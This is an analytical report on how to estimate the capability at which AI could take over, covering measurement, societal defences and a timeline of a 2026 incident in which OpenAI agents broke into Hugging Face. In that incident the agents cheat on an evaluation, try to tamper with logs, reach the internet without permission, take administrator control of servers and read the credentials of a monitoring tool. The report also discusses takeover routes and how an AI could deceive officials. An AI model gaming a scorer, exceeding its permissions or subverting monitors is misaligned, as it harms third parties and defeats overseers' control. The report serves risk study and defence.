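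METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) mainly concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks but had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is supposed to give warning before the danger arrives. If the threshold were the takeover level for any substantial *q*, METR could judge models that had crossed it to be low-risk only if it was also confident that they would not try to take over.

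The same investigation shows that whether a threshold has been crossed can depend on what it measures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Taken literally, that exceeds the tenfold speed-up that METR treats as a precursor to takeover risk. Yet the company's overall progress had only about doubled. People may overrate how much AI helps them, and METR's study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found little or no productivity gain from the tools of that time. A company that based its red line on self-reports would already have crossed it, even if it might be years from doing so by another measure.

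Even a well-measured company threshold leaves out most of what is needed to specify the takeover level. It specifies a capability, but usually not the chance of success, the AI's level of access or the state of the world's defences. The threshold therefore doesn't change when a government hardens its power grid or gives an AI control of its drones, although either would change the takeover level. A threshold can also miss a dangerous model. An AI that was ordinary at hacking and research but extraordinarily good at winning over heads of government could stay below the thresholds for hacking and research and still be above the takeover level.

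## Estimating the level from what the world can withstand

Test scores give at best half of the estimate, because they don't measure the world's defences or the AI's access. Similarly, predicting whether a town will flood requires knowing the height of the levee as well as the height the river is forecast to reach.

Estimating what the world can withstand requires knowing at least five things. Exposure is how much an AI could reach when a takeover attempt begins, such as servers, bank accounts, laboratories and weapons. Time to detect runs from the AI's first hostile step until somebody notices. Time to respond runs from then until people have stopped the AI, including time spent deciding whether the warning is real. Ability to recover is how well people can restore what the AI damaged or took. Ability to coordinate is whether everyone whose help is needed will act soon enough.

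### How response times affect the level

An AI's takeover attempt fails if people notice it, decide to act and stop it before the AI makes its control irreversible. A more capable AI needs less time to do this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI with a capability of 50 needs 100 days, and that every 10 extra points halve that time. If people take 20 days to stop an attempt, the AI needs a capability of about 73 to succeed. If they take 10 days, it needs about 83.

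Halving the longer part of the 20 days raises the level more. If people take 15 days to notice the attempt and 5 to respond, halving the detection time raises the level by about 7 points, while halving the response time raises it by only about 2.

Exposure and recovery affect W. An AI that already runs a country's payment system has less left to do, but if there are good backups, it must find and destroy those too. Coordination affects R. If stopping the AI takes six governments, and each independently has a 90% chance of acting within 20 days, the chance that all six act in time is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

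Nobody has measured W or R for a takeover. There is only a method for comparing how well countries could withstand some lesser AI risks, and a few incidents in which people had to stop something an AI system was doing.

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, borrow a method from disaster planning. Resilience can't be observed directly before a disaster, so planners first name the conditions that ought to produce it and then choose measurable stand-ins, called indicators, for each one. The framework sorts its indicators into three categories:

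- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm. The number of hospital beds per person is an indicator for biological attacks, and the share of people who use the internet is one for cyberattacks.
- **Coping capacity** covers what a society can use in the immediate aftermath, such as stockpiles of medicines, emergency services and security specialists.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or training more security staff.

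Gandhi and colleagues drew up indicators for the risks of cyberattacks and of chemical or biological attacks, and tried them on Australia. Some results were clearly useful. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and it did not require companies to screen synthetic DNA before selling it. Other results are hard to reconcile. An international index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

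The trial produced no overall score. Gandhi and colleagues had not defined an ideal level of resilience or collected comparable data for other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia's figures were good enough. Some of the indicators are also loose proxies. To estimate how many cybersecurity professionals Australia has, they used its 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, though most of these developers presumably don't work in cybersecurity.

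They considered including loss of control but left it out because they found that the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity to handle it were underdeveloped. The framework is also limited for assessing a takeover because it covers one country at a time, although stopping an AI might require several to act together. It also mostly counts resources, which are evidence that a country could respond but not of how long it would take.

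*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) similarly found that efforts to build resilience more generally are uneven and largely untested. The unevenness matters because an AI can choose the most neglected route. The lack of testing means that most plans for responding to AI have never been used against an AI dangerous enough to require them.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

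The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested some real defences. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on what its staff noticed before and after its agents broke in.

| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
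| **27 June** | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | Staff on call decided the evaluation could continue |
| **5 July** | A server had failed under the agents' activity, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
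| **19 July** | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Staff investigated and soon stopped the evaluation |
| **20 July** | OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to revoke them | It learned that Hugging Face had already done so |

Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from that last exchange that its agents were responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier.

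Agents first used the server to reach the internet on 26 May, and OpenAI stopped the evaluation 55 days later. A team noticed the agents' behaviour at about the time it began. Almost all of the delay came from people not understanding what they saw, or not telling those who could act on it. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or why it mattered. A more sensitive alarm would have helped little if staff had judged it the way they judged the one on 27 June.

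The agents worked much faster. By Willison's account, they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of between two and three a minute.

OpenAI's first attempt at recovery failed when agents got back on the internet less than two days after staff brought the rebuilt server online. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An attacker with access to the monitoring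 may be able to defeat several layers of defence at once.

On 20 July, within hours of understanding the problem, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family of models by 23 July, but it found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. Nothing suggests that the models resisted.

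### What the incidents of 2026 reveal

The agents were trying to pass a test. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. An AI attempting a takeover would have to keep control of what it captured, but these agents had no use for Hugging Face's servers beyond the evaluation.

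The timings are still evidence about R, though it's unclear in which direction they are biased. A careful attacker of the same ability might have stayed hidden longer, since it could have avoided overloading a server. On the other hand, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and its staff had reason to expect hacking because they were testing for it. People might react faster to the same behaviour from a model that was supposed to be answering emails.

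OpenAI has since changed its procedures. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of seeing worrying behaviour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says its present system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate already knowing the details of the attack. If the estimate is right, R has fallen from weeks to about an hour for attacks of this kind.

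Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and the response after 19 July fall outside those dates, so the response times come mainly from OpenAI's own report.

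Other incidents provide limited evidence. In June, an AI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not receive a report until September, so the authorities lost at least two months in which they could have responded. In test runs at the UK AI Security Institute in July, a human maintainer, someone who decides which changes go into a piece of software, rejected malicious code. That defence depended on one person's review, and an AI could submit code to thousands of projects at once. Neither case was a takeover attempt, and lasting control would have required far more than access to a portal or a change to a program.

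Axios also reports that in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Companies may not find or report such cases until another company's incident prompts them to. Any average detection time calculated from known incidents is probably too short, because it leaves out those that nobody has discovered.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the three investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack on Hugging Face was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get. Whether the warning raises the takeover level depends on how people outside the AI companies respond to it, especially governments, which would have to act if a company could not stop its own AI.

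### Government readiness

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to three AI emergencies: a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. For each, they wrote a plausible scenario and looked for points where the government would lack information or a plan.

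In the loss-of-control story, one generation of AI makes a company's research two to three times as fast, and the next makes it ten times as fast. Tests suggest the new model can nearly deceive the scientists overseeing it. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Officials have heard of the danger but rank it below threats from China.

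Their ten recommendations cover what they found missing or too weak in 2024. They wanted regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline answered by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors based inside AI companies, as in nuclear power stations. They also asked for a dedicated emergency unit, written plans with agreed triggers, regular drills and a clear division of duties among agencies. AI risks did not appear in the National Preparedness Report, the government's review of how ready the country is for disasters.

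The policies they assessed have since changed. President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI in January 2025. Wasil and colleagues had suggested that the AI Safety Institute might conduct the interviews, and that June the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The technology has also moved towards their story. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is close to the story's first stage.

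Outside investigators have worked inside an AI company, but only for a few days, at the company's invitation, and after the damage was done. A resident inspector could have seen the message board in May. In August 2026, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, according to Axios. The subpoena may establish who was at fault, but it came a month later, too late to stop the attack.

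The RAND Corporation has run the kind of drill that Wasil and colleagues recommended, though with a simulated government. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the National Security Council's most senior committee and recommended a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Among other urgent tasks, they needed to establish who or what was behind the attack. The events of July suggest that this would take time. The company whose agents had carried out the real attack did not know it was responsible until four days after Hugging Face's announcement. A president who mistook an AI's attack for a foreign government's might retaliate against that government.

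### Options of last resort

If detection and containment both failed, an AI might be running on computers all over the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three responses the United States might then try alone and at short notice.

| Option | What it might achieve | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear explosions in space**, whose electromagnetic pulses can damage electronics | Destroy computers and power supplies that the AI needs | Buildings shield many computers; people lose electricity and communications; other nuclear powers may retaliate |
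| **Shutting down the internet** | Stop the AI spreading and coordinating its copies | The internet has no central switch; hospitals, banks and armies depend on it; existing copies keep running |
| **Specialised AI** that competes with the rogue AI for computers or hunts it down | Slow the rogue AI or delete it | Nobody has built it; it might lose, or escape control itself |

Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong electromagnetic pulses could take about 150 nuclear explosions, and nobody could be sure of the effect without trying it. Such an attack would help only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting it, and an AI with shielded machines might recover first.

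An internet shutdown has a similar drawback. It would contain the AI but not remove it, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet. The world's networks are connected by more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, satellites and private links. Disabling the largest exchanges would disrupt most traffic, but a capable AI might find other paths.

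Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work, though highly speculative. It could run openly in large data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But an AI independent enough to win might also be too independent to control, and strict limits might make it lose.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His paper covers only extreme cases and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which might well work against an AI that had not yet spread.

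If Vermeer is right, people may have no practical way to remove an AI once it has spread widely enough, even if it still needs months to take control. That would shorten the effective W. In the example with invented numbers, halving W for every AI would lower the takeover level by 10 points.

### What a combined estimate would need

Joining both halves in one estimate would mean specifying the required chance of success (*q*), the route and the AI's access, then measuring what happens when the AI tries that route against people trying to stop it. METR's exercise at Anthropic, in which a researcher played a misbehaving AI, is a small version of this. A fuller version would let an AI play the attacker in a copy of a real network, give the defenders their normal duties without telling them when the attack would come, and continue long enough to test whether they could recover. It would also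 involve several organisations, since much of the delay may come from one organisation waiting for another.

Even good exercises would leave a wide range of plausible estimates. If defenders won ten in a row, the AI might still have a 25% chance of success in each, because an AI with that chance would lose all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Defenders would have to win 286 in a row to show with the same confidence that its chance was below 1%. Exercises also can't safely include some of the most important steps, such as deceiving a real head of government or taking command of real weapons. Researchers would have to estimate those separately and say how uncertain they were.

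Response times alone are a large source of uncertainty. With the invented numbers used earlier, knowing only that R is between 5 and 50 days would leave a 33-point range for the takeover level. A frontier gaining 15 points a year would take more than two years to cross that range, so AI could be above the takeover level for much of that time without anyone knowing.

Any such estimate would also go out of date quickly. One based on how OpenAI responded in early July would have been outdated by the end of August, because by then the company had removed the compromised server from its research systems and was expanding its monitoring. Official statistics are updated too slowly to keep up. Many of the health figures in the Australian trial, published in September 2025, came from an index compiled in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Meanwhile, a new model can appear within months,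 and a company can give it access to another system in an afternoon.

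## What would raise or lower the level

Many of the decisions that change the takeover level are made for unrelated reasons. A bank that repairs its software to keep out thieves also makes the world harder for an AI to overpower, while an army that buys autonomous drones to beat another army may make it easier.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the ways of reducing harm from AI into two groups. "Capability-modifying" measures change which AI systems exist and who can use them. "Adaptation" takes the systems as given and changes society so that they do less harm. Slowing frontier AI development is a capability-modifying measure, while most ways of raising the takeover level are forms of adaptation.

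They describe harm as the end of a chain. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation can interrupt any of the last three steps. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords:

- **Avoid.** The company makes the attack harder to attempt by keeping its staff's names and contact details private.
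- **Defend.** It makes the attack less likely to succeed by training staff to recognise such emails, and by letting only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- **Remedy.** It limits the damage from a successful attack by keeping some false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to a society that gradually hands its important decisions to AI. Regulators could keep AI out of certain jobs until it had proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. Auditors could check an AI's major decisions before anyone acted on them. If an AI in a powerful post still did harm, a government agency could remove it, as competition authorities break up companies. Removal works only while the agency can still overrule the AI. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures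 as illustrations and make no claims about their merits.

Five kinds of change can raise the takeover level, and each fits somewhere in the scheme.

| Change | Part of the scheme | Example | What it does to a takeover attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closing a route** | Avoid | DNA suppliers refuse to make the genes of a dangerous virus | The AI needs a different plan |
| **Limiting access** | Avoid | A bank's AI can read accounts but can't move money | The AI must win by skill what people might have given it |
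| **Adding an independent layer** | Defend | An officer confirms an order face to face | The AI must overcome another obstacle with different weaknesses |
| **Detecting and responding faster** | Defend | A monitoring system can pause an AI agent without waiting for a manager | The AI has less time to finish |
| **Recovering faster** | Remedy | Engineers practise restarting a power grid | The AI has less time to make its control permanent |

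An AI can choose its route to takeover, so any of these changes shifts the overall level most when it affects the easiest route. The evidence on how well these changes work is very uneven, and most of it comes from software.

### Software security

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the partners, who included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised them and other participants up to $100 million of free use. The aim was to find and repair flaws in important software before other developers built models that could exploit them. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting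 to it. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

In its May update, Anthropic reported that the project's partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. By October, the partners' total for April to July had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

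Flaws have been fixed much more slowly than they have been found. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches, or about one for every 14 flaws found, and notes that the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations. One patch may fix several flaws, so the share of flaws fixed could be higher than one in 14.

Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, has been patched even more slowly. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Most of the reports were still within the 90 days developers customarily get to fix a flaw, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

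Outsiders can't easily tell how much has changed since, because published counts of fixes disagree. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed, up only 15 from two months earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed patches in open-source projects later that month. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found a similar mismatch in September, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings but its detailed record showed only 202.

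Garrity also compared severity ratings. Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, but the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic's May update expected people to trust results the company would not publish in detail. He still accepted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the model was finding many flaws, some dangerous.

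Even a reliable count of repaired flaws would not show how much harder an attack had become. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But criminals look for the cheapest way to make money, and an AI attempting a takeover might use flaws they ignored in 2026. Some may also have gone unused because someone repaired them in time.

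A more useful measure is how many bugs a stronger model can still find after a weaker one has checked the code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave nine models the unrepaired source code of programs with 21 known bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models may have remembered some of them from training. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, the same three models found none, one and five. A developer who had used Opus 4.5 to find and fix bugs in that code would have left at least four of the nine for Mythos 5.2 to find.

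Real software shows the same pattern. In October, an unreleased Claude model built working attacks on several widely used programs, including one that could start another program on a Mac after the user merely opened a web page in Chrome. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google recorded 62 flaws in Chrome as a result and fixed them. Google had been a Glasswing partner since April, though that does not show how thoroughly it had checked Chrome before.

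One round of repairs may protect software from models about as capable as the one that checked it, but not from more capable ones. Developers have to repeat the work with each new model, and their software is most exposed when a new model exists but they haven't yet used it to check for flaws.

OpenAI started a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* reports that in the first week of its open-source branch, security engineers worked with 19 projects and found hundreds of genuine bugs. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced a specialised model for approved defenders. The company had used the model to search the core of a popular operating system and had found over 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater privileges.

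OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and critical infrastructure operators. If these organisations are among the worst defended, helping them could raise the takeover level more than further work on browsers would, since an AI can choose a poorly defended target. The organisations would still need staff to install the repairs.

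Organizations that find software flaws are now pressing developers to fix them faster. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, will reach 30 days a year later. The old deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, which Anthropic no longer believes. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will "burn out and give up". He and Anthropic could both be right, because shortening the deadline doesn't add people to do the work. Anthropic will also negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure,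 so some of the most important systems may stay exposed the longest.

### Biology

An AI that has designed a biological virus still needs someone to make it. The usual first step is to order DNA from a company, which can compare the order with the genes of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The United States had a national policy on such screening by November 2026, according to *AI #196* by the blogger thezvi.

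An AI could evade the screening of gene orders by buying from a company abroad that doesn't check, or by splitting the order among several companies so that none of them saw anything suspicious. It might also persuade a reputable laboratory to place the order, or design genes that don't resemble anything on the screening list. Each of these takes some skill, so screening raises the capability that an attack requires, but an AI close to the takeover level would probably have that skill. To catch a split order, companies would need to compare their orders with one another. Inspectors can test the system by placing disguised but harmless orders and counting how many are filled.

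Laboratories can detect an outbreak before doctors notice an unusual illness by looking for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from hospital patients. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak nine days earlier means finding it when an eighth as many people are infected. Early detection helps most when a disease starts in one place. An AI that arranged releases in fifty cities at once would leave far less time between the first detection and a worldwide epidemic.

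Stockpiles help with recovery. Smallpox vaccine protects only against smallpox and its close relatives, but masks and air filters can reduce the spread of almost any airborne disease, including a new one. They could protect essential workers while scientists developed a vaccine. For Covid-19, that took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first approvals, much faster than for any earlier vaccine against a new disease.

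Better protection from disease affects the takeover level less directly than it affects the death toll. An epidemic alone would not put an AI in charge, so the AI would have to use the crisis to gain control, for example by threatening a second release or running the emergency response. A country whose people could shelter safely for a year would be harder to blackmail and less likely to give an AI sweeping powers in a panic.

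### Power grids and armed forces

Physical systems can be hard to repair but fairly easy to operate without a computer, if people have kept the means to do so. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of several Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored power within hours, partly by driving to the substations and closing switches by hand. Nobody could hack these hand-operated switches, so they were an independent layer of defence. A company that replaces such switches with remote-controlled ones may save money but lower the takeover level.

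Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals, separate systems that don't all fail together, and drills for restarting a grid. Drills also show how well a grid would recover. An operator can disconnect a region from its main control system and time how long staff take to restore the supply without it, which is a better measure of resilience than a count of repaired flaws. AI companies are also beginning to help address the flaws. Anthropic's new access programme replaced Glasswing in October, and its most permissive level lets a small group of organisations test power grids, flight systems and the networks that transfer money between banks.

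In the armed forces, the simplest defence is to keep people in the chain of command. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2023 would have required this for the launch of nuclear weapons. Human approval is an independent check only if the person has information that the AI doesn't control. If an officer sees the battlefield only through a screen that the AI controls, the AI can get an order approved by showing an attack that isn't happening. A second radar feed that doesn't pass through the AI's software might be better protection than a second officer looking at the same screen.

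### Information

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to election manipulation. Social media companies could require proof that an account belongs to a person, and cameras could attach a signature to each photograph so that viewers can check where it came from. If manipulation succeeds anyway, a country can rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for various reasons.

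These measures protect voters, but an AI seeking political influence might need to persuade only a few dozen officials. Banks have more experience with deception aimed at a few people. At one bank, a Glasswing partner, criminals took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to try to obtain a $1.5 million transfer. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop it. Governments could require checks before officials act on an unusual order, such as calling back on a known number or confirming the order in person.

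Checking where a message came from doesn't show whether its sender has been misled. If an AI adviser convinces a president that a rival is about to attack, the president's order is genuine and passes every check of its origin. Independent advisers who can see the original evidence would help more than better signatures. Teaching people to expect fakes is also risky, because public figures can then dismiss real evidence as artificial. An AI's human allies could discredit true warnings about the AI in the same way.

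Barten and Martin speculate, in a table, about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in each domain. They also doubt that these fields are neglected. Cybersecurity and public health employ many people, so a newcomer may add little. But most of those people are preparing for criminals, hostile states and natural epidemics, and hardly anyone may be checking whether the defences would hold against an AI that attacked several domains at once.

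### How people create a state of vulnerability

A takeover can also become easier without any defence getting worse, because people keep giving AI systems more to do. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues concentrate on three things that people decide about an AI system:

- Its **deployment context** is what people use it for and where. They treat critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes contexts.
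- Its **affordances** are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or a robot arm.
- Its **permissions** are what it may do with them, such as sending an email without asking.

An AI that schedules repairs for a railway needs to read the maintenance records, but it doesn't need to change the signals. Stix and colleagues would give it only the permissions its task requires, an old rule in computer security called the principle of least privilege. They also warn that a future system might manipulate its users into granting it more. The railway's managers should therefore decide in advance who can extend the AI's permissions, rather than leaving the decision to whoever is on duty when the AI asks.

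Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to work against such limits as AI systems become more capable and more profitable to use in sensitive places. They think that unless people manage this pressure, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get by themselves, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger that loss, so they think the danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Society would then have to prevent a loss of control indefinitely, through monitoring, restrictions and emergency plans.

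That argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how likely each step is. The part about malfunctions applies better to disasters in general than to takeovers. A faulty system with control of weapons might kill millions of people, but lasting control of human affairs would probably take sustained, purposeful action. The part about access applies directly to takeovers, because the same competition that drives companies to build more capable AI also drives their customers to rely on it. Competition can therefore lower the takeover level even as it makes the most advanced AI more capable.

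Military command is the clearest case of people lowering the level by handing authority to AI. An army might begin with an AI that shoots down incoming missiles, because people react too slowly, then let it move its own launchers to avoid being hit, and then let it coordinate with drones. Each step could be sensible by itself, and a country that refused might lose to one that didn't. By the end, the AI would not need to defeat the army, and fewer soldiers could refuse an order. The army could limit this loss of control by keeping each system's authority narrow and practising how to withdraw it.

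### When switching off costs too much

Dependence slows people's response even when they could stop the AI. Let p be the chance that a warning about an AI is genuine, H the harm that switching it off would prevent if so, and S the cost of switching it off. A government that compares the expected costs will act when p × H is greater than S, or in other words when

p > S / H.

Suppose the harm would be $500 billion. If switching the AI off costs $5 billion, the government should act once it is more than 1% sure the warning is genuine. If the country comes to rely on the AI for its payments, hospitals and deliveries, so that switching it off would cost $250 billion, the government will wait until it is 50% sure. If new evidence doubles the odds every two days, going from 1% to 50% takes about 13 days. In the earlier invented example relating response time to capability, lengthening the response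 from 10 days to 23 would lower the takeover level from about 83 to about 71.

A permanent loss of control would cost far more than $500 billion, so a government that saw even a small chance of one should act. But an early warning is more likely to look like a technical fault. Cheap ways of doing without the AI, such as paper records that can keep a hospital running for a week or an older system that can process a bank's payments, reduce S and make people more willing to use the off switch.

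Switching off an AI is also more disruptive when many institutions rely on the same model, because it stops all of them. Sharing a model also makes the institutions easier to deceive. Suppose an AI needs to deceive at least six of ten government agencies, and a given trick works on one AI adviser in ten. The chance of deceiving six or more is about one in 7,000 if the agencies use ten different advisers that fail independently, but one in ten if they all use the same one. However, each additional model brings its own chance of being misaligned, so a country with varied AI systems might have more small failures but fewer that affect everything at once.

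### Does an AI need human industry?

AI systems run on computers that people build, power and repair. On one optimistic view, an AI that destroyed human industry in a takeover would therefore soon destroy itself. The argument is strongest for electricity, because much of a power grid would probably fail within days or weeks without people to balance supply and demand and repair the lines. Computers last longer. If 5% of an AI's servers failed every year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after 13 years. An AI with its own solar panels and batteries might therefore have years to build what it needed, if it had machines that could do the building.

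An AI that needed human industry would also have a stronger reason to keep people alive than to leave them in charge. Conquerors have often lived off the work of the people they conquered. An AI that controlled wages, food supplies and the police could keep power stations staffed, and most of the staff might do the same jobs as before. Dependence on human industry therefore makes extinction less likely while it lasts, but it raises the takeover level only if people could use it against the AI.

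Essential workers could resist the AI by refusing to work. Enough of them would have to join the strike, and they would have to know what was happening and trust one another. The AI could try to prevent this by deceiving them or by rewarding anyone who kept working. That would be difficult with a million workers spread over many countries and companies.

Robotics would weaken this defence in two ways. First, the AI would need fewer people to cooperate. If a thousand technicians could keep all of its computers running, it might be able to pay them, watch them or lock them in. Second, the AI could eventually need no people at all. That change might be abrupt, because a system that can do everything except replace a worn-out transformer still depends on whoever can replace it. Statistics on automation could therefore mislead. If machines did 98% of the work and the other 2% was essential, people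 might still have a great deal of bargaining power, but they might lose most of it within a year if machines took over the rest.

Robots would also give an AI more to take over. If a factory robot accepts new instructions over the internet, anyone who breaks into its owner's computers can use it. If the robots can make more robots, an AI that seizes a few factories can expand without buying anything or persuading anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to use human infrastructure only until it has built something better, and widespread networked robots would shorten that period.

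Owners could build robots that accept new instructions only from someone standing next to them, and governments could require that people remain able to run power stations and chip factories. Both measures would cost money every year but help only in an emergency, so competing companies would tend to drop them unless the law required them.

### Side effects of defence

Some defences create new ways to take over. A model that can find flaws in a power company's systems can also help someone break into them, and defenders need a version that won't refuse to look for those flaws. In OpenAI's tests, its specialised model carried out 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as finding ways past a login, while the ordinary model carried out 1.5%. OpenAI says that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment", and tells customers to keep them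 away from sensitive systems and the open internet and to review what they do. There is some precedent for this concern, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a cybersecurity evaluation with some of their safeguards off.

Using AI to repair software could also introduce new weaknesses. If one company's model writes the patches for most of the world's software, a misaligned version could leave similar flaws in all of it. A developer could have a different company's model check each patch, but this would take more time from maintainers, who already have too little.

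Surveillance has a similar problem. To find a hidden AI or a secret laboratory, a government might want records of who buys chips, rents servers, uses unusual amounts of electricity and orders DNA. Anyone who controlled those records would know a lot about who could resist them. Bernardi and colleagues argue that monitoring ever smaller AI developers would be undesirable as well as difficult, and they offer adaptation partly as an alternative. But some of the adaptations they propose also need surveillance, such as detecting intruders and verifying that social media users are human.

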